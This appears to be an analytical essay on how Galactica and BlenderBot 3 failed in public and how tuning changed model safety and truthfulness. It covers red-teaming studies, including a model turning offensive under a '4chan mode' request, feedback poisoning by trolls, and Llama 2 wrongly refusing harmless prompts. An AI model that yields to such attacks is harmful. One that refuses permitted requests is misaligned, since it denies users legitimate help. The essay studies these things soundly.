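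The demo did have a filter, so "without checks" is not quite accurate. Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had blocked certain words, and said this had also caused a backlash when the filter caught harmless uses. He presumably meant that nothing checked whether the output was true. Meta warned people in four disclaimers, but the website also promised access to what humanity knows about the universe. Sanseviero, who had seen the page, still thought the warnings should have been clearer.

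Taylor gave two reasons for having a public demo. The team wanted to be first, ahead of much larger rivals such as OpenAI. It also wanted to collect real questions from scientists, which it hoped to use later for instruction tuning and RLHF. But journalists asked Galactica about other things. Taylor admitted that the team should have expected this, and he is not sure that RLHF would have saved the demo.

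He also told Lambert that there is a story behind the takedown that would astonish people, but that he may not be free to tell it. Nobody has published that story. Pineau's explanation may be true but incomplete, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the withdrawal as a direct response to the quality of the output.

### The temperature setting

Taylor thinks the demo's sampling temperature did particular damage to the citations. The team had set it to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the references less accurate.

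Temperature controls how adventurous a language model is when it picks the next token. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula in which *T* is the temperature:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all candidates and makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities the model learned. Lower temperatures favour the leading candidates, and close to zero the software picks the top one every time.

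If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes them to about 69%, 26% and 5%. The software still picks one of the two less likely candidates nearly a third of the time. This is often an advantage in ordinary prose, because many words can continue a sentence, and always picking the most likely one tends to produce dull, repetitive text.

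A title has only one correct wording. If it is ten tokens long and the model picks the right token 95% of the time at each step, it gets the whole title right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A wrong token early on can also lead the model to produce a plausible title that belongs to no paper. With the temperature near zero, the same model would have got this title right every time.

So the setting probably raised the number of fabricated references. The team could have avoided much of that harm by having the software lower the temperature at the marker that opened every citation and raise it again after the closing marker. But temperature cannot explain most of the complaints. Accuracy was already poor, at 36.6%. And a lower temperature would not have prevented an article praising crushed glass under the heading "The benefits of eating crushed glass", because that is the most likely text to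 follow such a heading.

### Good scores and a bad reception

Galactica did well on most of its makers' safety tests, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that it was significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models. Within days of the launch, Ars Technica reported in a headline that the model wrote racist and inaccurate scientific literature. Both claims can be true because the tests didn't measure what the headline described.

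CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotypes using 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, compared with 69.5 for Meta's general-purpose OPT-175B and 67.2 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, though it did worse than both on age. On StereoSet, the other stereotype test, a higher combined score is better. Galactica scored 65.6, compared with 60.0 for OPT-175B and 60.8 for text-davinci-002.

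Galactica had no instruction tuning, yet it did better on both tests than OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had been trained to follow instructions. This complicates using Galactica as an example of how models behaved before such training. The likely reason for the result is that scientific papers contain fewer stereotypes than the internet does. But both tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to existing sentences, without having it write anything. A model can rate a stereotype as fairly unlikely and still produce an essay on it when a user supplies the title.

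For the toxicity test, the researchers took 5,000 opening phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, had each model continue every phrase 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language. Galactica's continuations were substantially less toxic than those of the other models, even after toxic openings. But each continuation was only 20 tokens long, or about 15 words, while the demo wrote whole articles. The alarming articles were also polite, so the classifier would have found no insults in, for example, a calm encyclopedia entry on why crushed glass is good for you.

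TruthfulQA came closest to measuring the problem. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, many of them written to tempt people into repeating popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version that Taylor and colleagues used, the model has to find the one true answer among several options. Galactica got 26% right, only slightly better than guessing. OPT-175B got 21%, and BLOOM, another open model, got 19%. Taylor and colleagues called Galactica's performance low and sensibly concluded that, since they had selected their corpus so carefully, bad training data could not be the only reason language models did poorly on the test.

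Another warning, in a table at the back of the paper, comes from Known Unknowns, one of the 57 general tasks the team ran. The task tests whether a model can tell questions that have a known answer from questions that nobody can answer. The largest Galactica model scored 41.3%, the lowest of the five models in the table and below the 50% expected from random guessing. The task has only a few dozen questions, so the gap may be chance. Still, the result gave no sign that Galactica could tell when a question was beyond its knowledge, and the paper does not discuss it.

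The scores also ranked Galactica against other language models, while its users compared it with textbooks and search engines. When the team asked for 434 well-known equations by name, Galactica got 68.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 49.0%. To researchers in the field, that was a clear win, but a student looking up a formula would have got a wrong one nearly a third of the time, with no sign that it was wrong.

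In a more useful test, the model would have written a few dozen articles in the demo's format and at the demo's temperature, and specialists would have checked each claim and reference. The paper reports no such test, but Black, Commelin and others carried out a rough version in public during the two days the demo was open.

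## BlenderBot 3: evidence from deployment logs

BlenderBot 3 stayed online for months, compared with two days for Galactica, and Meta kept the conversations of users who agreed to share them. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 of these conversations, which contain about 2.76 million messages from the bot. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often BlenderBot 3 gave bad replies, which nobody can do for Tay or Galactica.

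### How the system produced a reply

BlenderBot 3 checked a user's message before doing anything else with it. According to Meta AI's technical report, a safety classifier assessed the message in the context of the conversation, and a keyword list caught particular words. If either flagged the message, the bot changed the subject. The bot also checked for signs of intended self-harm and for medical subjects such as Covid-19, for which Meta had prepared messages.

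Otherwise, the language model made two yes-or-no decisions: whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored notes. For a search, the model wrote a query, the search engine Mojeek returned documents, and the model copied out a relevant passage. If it did neither, it picked a topic from the conversation. It then wrote a reply based on the conversation and whatever it had gathered. It could also write a new note for later, such as "I have a black cat" if a user mentioned that their cat was black.

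The safety classifier and the keyword list then checked the reply. If either flagged it, the user saw a change of subject instead. Behrooz and colleagues write that the interface also displayed a notice, separate from the bot's messages, that a safety check had stopped the topic. Any failure rate calculated from what users saw therefore measures the model and its filters together.

Meta trained the model to copy passages word for word so that it would invent fewer facts. Copying doesn't help if the source page is wrong or the model misreads it. In one of Meta's own examples, the bot brought up the Thunderbolt, a ride at Coney Island, but missed the part of its Wikipedia source about the ride closing in 1982 and being demolished in 2000.

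### Human feedback without online learning

In the title of its technical report, Meta described an agent that "continually learns", but it explained in a footnote that training would take place in large batches and that the model was "not updated online". So BlenderBot 3 had fixed weights. The researchers cited Tay as a case of hostile users, and their design ruled out the kind of poisoning that some people suspect happened to Tay.

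Meta had nevertheless used human feedback before the launch. It fine-tuned its base model, OPT-175B, on roughly 4 million examples, some of them from a project described in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung et al., 2023). Crowdworkers chose from about 1,000 tasks, such as finding a recipe, and asked earlier chatbots for help. When a reply was poor, they identified the step that had gone wrong and supplied a better search query, passage or reply.

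Meta's accounts differ on how it used this feedback. Meta AI's launch post suggests that BlenderBot 3 used Director, the method in which a classifier helps choose the words. The technical report says that the released version used the crowdworkers' corrections "but not yet DIRECTOR". The report is more specific and probably right. If so, BlenderBot 3's tuning was closer to instruction tuning than to RLHF, because the model learned from examples of good behaviour rather than scores or preferences.

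### The offensive replies of August 2022

Meta opened the site on a Friday, and by Monday users had posted many bad replies from the bot. Hearing reported that Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, shared screenshots in which the bot wrote that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". The bot also told Horwitz that Trump would start a third term in 2024, according to Futurism. Other replies were merely odd, such as its claims at different times to be a Christian and a plumber.

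Many journalists enjoyed BlenderBot 3's remarks about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It told the BBC that he had done "a terrible job" of testifying before Congress, as Geo News (2022) relayed. But Meyer found that it had also called him "a good businessman" and "great and a very smart man". These contradictions suggest that its answers depended on the wording of the question and on what its search returned, rather than on any settled view of Zuckerberg.

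The screenshots don't show where the offensive claims came from. Some may have come from web pages the bot found, and others from OPT-175B's original training text, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions. In either case, the model did not learn them from trolls after its release. The filters also missed the sentence about America's super rich. It contains no slur, so a keyword list would not catch it, and the classifier evidently let it through.

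Meta had warned users in its launch announcement that the bot could make rude or offensive comments. Joelle Pineau defended the demo on 8 August, arguing that public tests were needed to close the gap between research systems and finished products. She added that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate. Meyer found the defence fair enough and remarked on how much attitudes had changed since Microsoft pulled Tay. Meta later published the conversations, which supports Pineau's claim that the demo had a research purpose. But the later data show that her 0.11% figure is much less reassuring than it looks.

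Meta's papers and project pages give no closing date for the demo, which outlasted Galactica's.

### How often it was inappropriate, and who judged

Meta published several measurements of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate-response rate:

| Messages from the bot | Judge | Rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,197 messages from an early trial | Users, who could flag a message if they wished | 0.16% |
| 260,000 messages from the first days after launch | Users | 0.11% |
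| 2.76 million messages, 5 August to 17 November 2022 | Users | 0.10% |
| Sample from the same period, all conversations | Crowdworkers, majority of three | 1.1% |
| Standard conversations only | Crowdworkers, majority of three | 0.59% |
| Adversarial conversations only | Crowdworkers, majority of three | 2.4% |

The users' figures fall over time, but the drop is too small to show that the bot improved. The early trial's 0.16% comes from only about 15 flagged messages, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 0.09% to 0.27%. The later figures are well within that range.

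Users' flags were also a poor guide to what crowdworkers considered inappropriate. The crowdworkers' rates for adversarial and standard conversations differed widely, but users flagged almost the same share in both, 0.104% and 0.099%. Users who were trying to make the bot say something awful had little reason to report it when it did. Others may have been busy talking. One participant told Behrooz and colleagues that he or she would not evaluate the bot until after the chat.

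When users did flag a message as inappropriate, crowdworkers often disagreed. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 2,272 such messages, and they called 45.8% of them good. The flags were still somewhat informative, since crowdworkers called 82.5% of messages without any feedback good. But users would flag only about 100 in 100,000 messages, and crowdworkers would object to about 54 of those. At the rate crowdworkers themselves found inappropriate messages, there would be about 1,100 in the 100,000, so users caught at most about one in twenty.

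Crowdworkers are better placed to estimate how common bad replies were, because they had to judge every message they were given. They may still be wrong about individual replies, since a user may take offence for personal reasons that a stranger reading the reply later can't see. Their estimate also rests on a sample of only about 6,200 bot messages, of which they judged about 70 inappropriate.

The line between standard and adversarial conversations is somewhat arbitrary too, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Their threshold of 5% flagged messages put 26% of conversations in the adversarial group. With a threshold of 1%, the group grows to 47%, and the rates fall to 1.8% in adversarial conversations and 0.3% in standard ones. Lowering the threshold therefore halves the rate in standard conversations, which makes BlenderBot 3 look better behaved with well-meaning users.

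None of these rates covers everything the press complained about. Users who disliked a reply could mark it as inappropriate, or as nonsensical or incorrect. A claim that Trump was still president would fit better in the second category. Crowdworkers judged 6.0% of the bot's messages nonsensical, and said that another 6.4% ignored what the user had just said. By their account, BlenderBot 3's messages were nonsensical or off-topic far more often than they were offensive. They also judged 10.3% of the users' own messages inappropriate, a considerably higher rate than the bot's.

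### From messages to conversations

A rate of 1.1% sounds low, but people judge a chatbot by its conversations, and each conversation gives it several chances to go wrong. If *p* is the chance that a message is inappropriate, and a conversation contains *n* messages from the bot, the chance of at least one inappropriate message is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that one bad reply makes another no more or less likely. Standard conversations averaged 11.7 bot messages, so at a rate of 0.59% the formula gives 1 − 0.9941^11.7, or about 7%. Adversarial conversations averaged 13.3 bot messages, so at a rate of 2.4% it gives about 28%.

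These percentages imply that about 11,000 standard and 17,000 adversarial conversations in Xu and colleagues' analysis had at least one inappropriate reply. Together, these are about 12% of the total.

The true share was probably lower. Inappropriate replies are likely to cluster, because a conversation that has turned to an ugly subject tends to stay on it. If they always came in pairs, the estimates would fall to about 3% and 15%. Using the average length also exaggerates the result slightly, because in a very long conversation many of the bad replies come after the first one and don't change the count. Even so, thousands of people would have seen something inappropriate.

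This explains how Pineau could cite a tiny failure rate while newspapers easily found failures. At the crowdworkers' rate, the 260,000 messages she mentioned would include nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones, and a reporter needs only one screenshot for a story. Cutting that rate by 90% would still leave almost 300 bad replies in the first few days. A later assistant could therefore behave far better than BlenderBot 3 and still cause embarrassing headlines, particularly if it had many more users.

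### BlenderBot 3 against InstructGPT

Meta also compared BlenderBot 3 with a version of InstructGPT called text-davinci-002. The researchers took 300 subjects from Wikipedia's current events pages for July 2022 and asked both systems for the latest news about each. People who compared the answers judged BlenderBot 3's more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%. The systems were practically tied on truth, where BlenderBot 3 won 51% of the time, and exactly tied on which answer was more interesting. InstructGPT won only on which answer was more sensible, with 57%.

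BlenderBot 3 gave more current answers than InstructGPT because it could search the web, while InstructGPT had only what it had learned in training. Meta also added "news july 2022" to BlenderBot 3's searches. The result therefore shows the value of a search engine, but little about the companies' tuning methods.

The two systems tied on truthfulness, but they answered differently. InstructGPT often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the subject, which the judges could hardly mark as untrue. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy details from search results, which made it more informative but also meant it could repeat their errors. A user who wants news would often prefer BlenderBot 3's answer, while a company worried about bad publicity would prefer InstructGPT's. This difference in willingness to answer could by itself make one assistant look much safer than another, even if neither knew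 more. Meta did not report which system was more offensive, which would have been a more useful comparison for judging InstructGPT's training.

The launch post reported BlenderBot 3's wins on currency and specificity but left out its loss on sensibleness, and it called the comparison model GPT-3. Readers could easily have thought that BlenderBot 3 had beaten OpenAI's base model, when it was compared with a tuned one.

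### Learning from hostile users

BlenderBot 3's weights were fixed while it was running, which protected it from trolls, but Meta planned to retrain it on users' conversations and feedback. Trolls could then have corrupted the next version by marking vile replies as good. The technical report summarises a companion study of this problem, for which researchers built a test called SafetyMix.

With standard training on user feedback, a model had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpful and 31% when half of them were trolls. The researchers tried to reduce this error by training a model on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the users' labels in the rest. A single disagreement may be an honest mistake, but a user whose labels repeatedly disagree with the predictions is more likely to be a troll, so the researchers could remove that user's data.

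| Method, with 50% trolls | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31% |
| Removing suspicious users | 23% |
| Removing suspicious messages | 19% |
| Removing both | 12% |
| Removing all trolls, with perfect knowledge of who they are | 8% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages gave most of the benefit of knowing exactly who the trolls were. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

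The method helped much less with real users. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on feedback from the public site, and it classified replies correctly 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%, while training on crowdworkers' judgements instead gave 88.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with SafetyMix's error rates, but they suggest that deliberate sabotage was a smaller problem than careless or idiosyncratic feedback. Xu and colleagues also thought much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine, and a user who insults a chatbot may still rate its replies honestly.

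### BlenderBot 3x

To build BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues went back to OPT-175B and trained it on BlenderBot 3's original data and the new conversations. Few messages had received feedback, so they used a reward model and an updated safety classifier to label the rest as good or bad.

From the good replies, the model learned in the usual way, by raising the probability of each token. For the bad ones, the team used a method called the Cringe loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from the behaviour its developers want, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. At each token of a bad reply, the method picks another token that the model itself considers likely, and trains the model to prefer that one. A loss of this kind has the form:

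loss = −log( exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)) )

Here s₋ is the model's score for the token in the bad reply, and s₊ its score for the alternative. The loss is about 2.13 if the bad token scores 2 points higher than the alternative, but only about 0.13 if it scores 2 points lower, which leaves the model little to learn from that pair. The new model then generated new replies, which the team labelled automatically and used to train it again, for three rounds in all.

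The share of responses that crowdworkers rated good rose from 85.3% to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second, and finally 94.4%. The inappropriate-response rate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Since both models started from OPT-175B, this is good evidence that further training on feedback can improve a chatbot already trained on some feedback. But the crowdworkers saw replies from only 213 conversations, which the researchers had all selected as safe, so the test doesn't show how well BlenderBot 3x would have responded to the users who had caused the most trouble.

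Xu and colleagues also put BlenderBot 3x on the public site. Users flagged 0.07% of its messages as inappropriate, and 0.15% of those from BlenderBot 3 using the same updated safety classifier. The lower rate is encouraging, but the trial covered only 957 conversations, so the two percentages probably represent about a dozen flags in total.

The evidence on hostile conversations comes from experiments on a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters. In the most adversarial conversations, the original version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time. Training on good and bad replies in general did not help, as the trained version gave safe replies 59.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some replies labelled good may still have been unsafe.

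They then added examples aimed at safety. Teaching the model a single stock reply for sensitive subjects made it safe 99.4% of the time, but it also began using the reply in harmless conversations, and its score from the reward model fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The best fix was to vary the stock replies by subject and train the model not to use them in safe conversations. This version was safe 99.6% of the time and kept the reward score of 90.4%.

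The 99.6% figure is probably too high, because the classifier that graded the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples used in training. The failure of the general feedback is more informative, because it shows that people's ratings can make a chatbot more pleasant and coherent without making it safer with hostile users. What the feedback was about therefore matters more than whether a system was trained on human feedback.

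### Who is missing from the logs

The logs cover adults in the United States who chatted in English, accepted the terms, and left a box ticked to share their conversations. Users could untick the box at any time, and those who did may have talked about different things. Meta recruited some users through advertisements, while others presumably came because they had read that the bot was offensive. All of them had promised not to provoke it, but some evidently did. The rates describe how BlenderBot 3 behaved with these users, and they could be quite different in another country or for a less notorious chatbot.

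Within those limits, the logs are unusually good evidence. Meta eventually released more than 353,000 conversations, so other researchers can recount the inappropriate replies using their own definitions. Xu and colleagues believed this was the first public dataset of its kind, and Microsoft has released nothing comparable for Tay.

The logs can't show how much BlenderBot 3's original tuning had achieved, because the analysis includes no public conversations with its untuned base model, OPT-175B. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory tests in the technical report, in which Meta turned off the safety filters and used three automatic tools to flag unsafe replies. After harmless messages, the tools flagged 5.0% of OPT-175B's replies and 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's. After unsafe messages that were not designed to trick the model, the figures were 38.9% and 21.7%. But after messages written to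 provoke the model, BlenderBot 3 did slightly worse than OPT-175B, at 27.8% against 22.2%. OPT-175B's figure for provocative messages rose to 30.0% when the researchers gave it example conversations to imitate, so which model did better on these messages depends on how the base model is prompted.

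## Experiments that compare a model before and after tuning

Meta compared BlenderBot 3 with its base model as a minor part of a project with other aims. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have published fuller comparisons of other models before and after tuning, and outsiders can now make the same kind of comparison with open models.

These experiments are the strongest available evidence that tuning changes behaviour. The two versions of the model share a design, a size and their original training text, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the added training. The results also depend on which examples, judges and method the developers use for that training.

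### The training procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The first was instruction tuning. Contractors wrote responses that showed how the model should behave, using about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these responses token by token, just as it had learned to predict web pages.

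Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train the reward model. For each comparison, training adjusts the reward model to make this loss smaller:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score for a response to that prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the difference between two responses' scores into the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

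Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points higher than another. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, it predicts an 88% chance that a contractor will prefer the first. If the contractor does, the loss is only 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If the contractor chooses the second, the gap is −2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises the second response's score relative to the first. The Cringe loss used to train BlenderBot 3x has the same form, but it compares single tokens instead of whole responses.

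The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as often. It therefore learned a rough average of some 40 people's judgements, which OpenAI's instructions to them had also shaped.

In the third step, the language model writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

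r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here y is a response the model has written to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that response. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave it before this step began. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. β sets how heavily the model is penalized for that movement.

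OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training has doubled the probability of every token in a 100-token response, the logarithm is 100 × log 2, or about 69, and the penalty is about 1.4. The response would need 1.4 more points of reward to offset it. Without a penalty, a model can drift towards text that the reward model overrates and people dislike. Meta used a similar formula for the successor to Llama, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the penalty reduced this problem and made training more stable.

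Reinforcement learning also made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tasks, so OpenAI mixed text prediction into the training to limit the decline. This combined training used less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT's rate of made-up information was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

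The results on truthfulness and toxicity are more mixed. These are the scores for models with 175 billion parameters:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | InstructGPT, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
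| Toxicity score, asked to be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Training on demonstrations raised TruthfulQA scores only a little, and nearly all the improvement came with reinforcement learning. The middle column is only approximately a halfway point, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a slightly different instruction-tuned model. The TruthfulQA figures come from automatic scoring. OpenAI's researchers also had people judge the answers, and they describe that improvement more modestly, as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

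The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a classifier that Galactica's developers also used. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less toxic when given no instruction about tone. When asked to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because OpenAI had trained it to do what users asked. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user wanted something harmful. This version of InstructGPT would have complied more readily than GPT-3 with users like those who dictated slurs to Tay.

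OpenAI found no improvement in bias either. It tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, the set of paired sentences on which Galactica had done well, but scored them by how evenly they divided probability between the two sentences in each pair, with 1 for an even split. InstructGPT scored 0.413 and GPT-3 scored 0.410. With instructions to be respectful, InstructGPT fell to 0.243 and GPT-3 to 0.362, so the tuned model was more biased by this measure. However, the measure counts any strong preference as bias, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that tuning had just made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotyped.

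InstructGPT also accepted absurd premises, as Galactica had. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They thought this happened because the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. The result supports Ross Taylor's doubt that RLHF would have saved Galactica's demo, at least if Meta's tuning data had also lacked such prompts.

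### Llama 2 before and after chat tuning

A year later, Meta reported much larger improvements. It tested Llama 2 before and after tuning it for chat, using TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces hateful text about various groups of people. It also tested two rival open models, Falcon and MPT, and the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | True and informative: before → after | Toxic: before → after |
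|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33.3% → 57.0% | 21.3% → 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 41.9% → 62.2% | 26.1% → 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 43.5% → 67.2% | 21.2% → 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 50.2% → 64.1% | 24.6% → 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 26.0% → 28.0% | 14.5% → 7.9% |
| MPT, 7 billion | 29.1% → 30.0% | 22.3% → 16.3% |

Tuning almost eliminated toxic output from Llama 2, while Falcon and MPT gained no more than about two points on truthfulness and stayed fairly toxic. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "tuned" as a single condition that a system either meets or doesn't. (TruthfulQA here required models to write their own answers, so the scores are not comparable with Galactica's 26% on the multiple-choice version.)

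Meta's tuning put far more emphasis on safety than OpenAI's had. Its annotators wrote prompts meant to draw unsafe replies, and wrote a safe reply to each. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model was already writing detailed safe replies, and Meta switched to RLHF. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used only the safety score as the reward when it had marked a prompt as risky or when that score was very low.

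In one experiment, Meta isolated the effect of safety data by training six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from zero to about 100,000 safety examples. Versions trained on more safety data scored better on risky prompts, and their helpfulness scores hardly changed. Meta scored the responses with its own reward models, which is a weakness because developers also train models to score well on them. But the result is consistent with the experiments on hostile conversations for BlenderBot 3x.

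Safety training also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

### Attacks on four kinds of model

Fixed prompts can make a model look safer than it is, because they don't adapt when it refuses. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its faults and can change tactics as they go. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to say harmful things. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which kind they were talking to. Each kind came in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

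| Kind of model | How it worked | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model with one example conversation to imitate | The baseline |
| Prompted | A base model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as the plain model |
| Filtered | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and a reward model picked the two least harmful | The hardest |
| RLHF | The prompted model after further training to please the same reward model | Harder as the model got larger |

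At the largest size, the RLHF model was as resistant as the filtered one. This is equally good evidence for RLHF and for filtering, which did not change the model's weights. Someone chatting with the two systems could not have told which one Anthropic had trained to be harmless, although the filtered model did tend to be harmless by being evasive.

The evidence for RLHF depends partly on the measure. Its advantage at larger sizes appeared in scores from the reward model, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well on. The crowdworkers' ratings of how well their own attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. But those ratings were noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

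Neither method made the models safe. Ganguli and colleagues found many harmful replies from both, and in informal tests the RLHF model turned offensive when asked to enter "4chan mode", a request that the users who corrupted Tay on its first day would probably have tried.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The early experiments are limited because developers mostly tested their own models, and those models are now old. Newer open model families make outside tests easier, because their makers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. The most complete example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first.

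Both lines go through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the loss given above but replaces each score r(x, y) with β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). Training therefore increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model.

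The developers of Olmo 3 did not have people compare responses. For many of the pairs, they took one response from a large model and one from a much smaller model, and assumed that the large model's was better. For others, they used an AI judge. In the final stage, the rewards came from AI judges and from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematics answer was correct. The results are therefore evidence about tuning in general more than about learning from human feedback.

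Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7-billion-parameter versions 436 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from another called AILuminate. An AI judge decided whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. These are the percentages that did:

| After this stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
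|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Instruction tuning produced almost all of the improvement in safety, and DPO then reversed a little of it. The most likely explanation is the training data. About 5% of the prompts for Instruct's first stage, or some 110,000, came from safety datasets. The reinforcement learning stage used general chat, mathematics and code. DPO included safety prompts, but its pairs favored answers from a more capable model, and such answers can be more harmful when the request is harmful.

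Small differences in the table mean little. When Latif and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Instruct model a second time, its SORRY-Bench rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, which matched the final model's rate. The rise on AILuminate from 4.8% to 9.8% is harder to dismiss because it means about 60 more harmful answers. The results also depend on the test. Think improved at every stage on Ettinger and colleagues' own safety measure, from 65.8 to 67.7 and then 70.7 (higher is better), but DPO made it worse on the outside tests.

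Reinforcement learning by itself is not a safety method. Ettinger and colleagues also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations. Latif and colleagues found that the version rewarded for following precise instructions helped with 10.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, while the version rewarded for general chat helped with 55.7%, well above the base model. Training can make a model better at helping with crimes if nothing in the reward discourages it.

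Truthfulness follows a different pattern. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the same Instruct models by counting how many of the factual claims in their answers a source supported. Compared with instruction tuning alone, DPO produced more supported claims and more refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. This matches InstructGPT, where most of the gain on TruthfulQA came late. The study also trained the Olmo 3 base model on demonstrations rewritten to fit what it already knew. With instruction tuning alone, this model had a higher share of supported claims than any of the released versions. Better demonstrations can therefore also make a model more truthful, without the later stages.

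In these models, demonstrations had the largest effect on safety, and the later stages had the largest effect on truthfulness. This finding comes from a few training recipes and may not hold for others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. It tested five sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse. Olmo 3's Instruct and Think models went through the stages in only one order, and Instruct's developers started it from the instruction-tuned Think model instead of the base model.

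A smaller project offers some support for the importance of demonstrations. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model with about a billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked the good response above the bad one every time during training, but the replies it wrote did not change. A developer who looked only at the training measurements would have reported a success. The model was tiny and had few examples, so DPO may well work better elsewhere.

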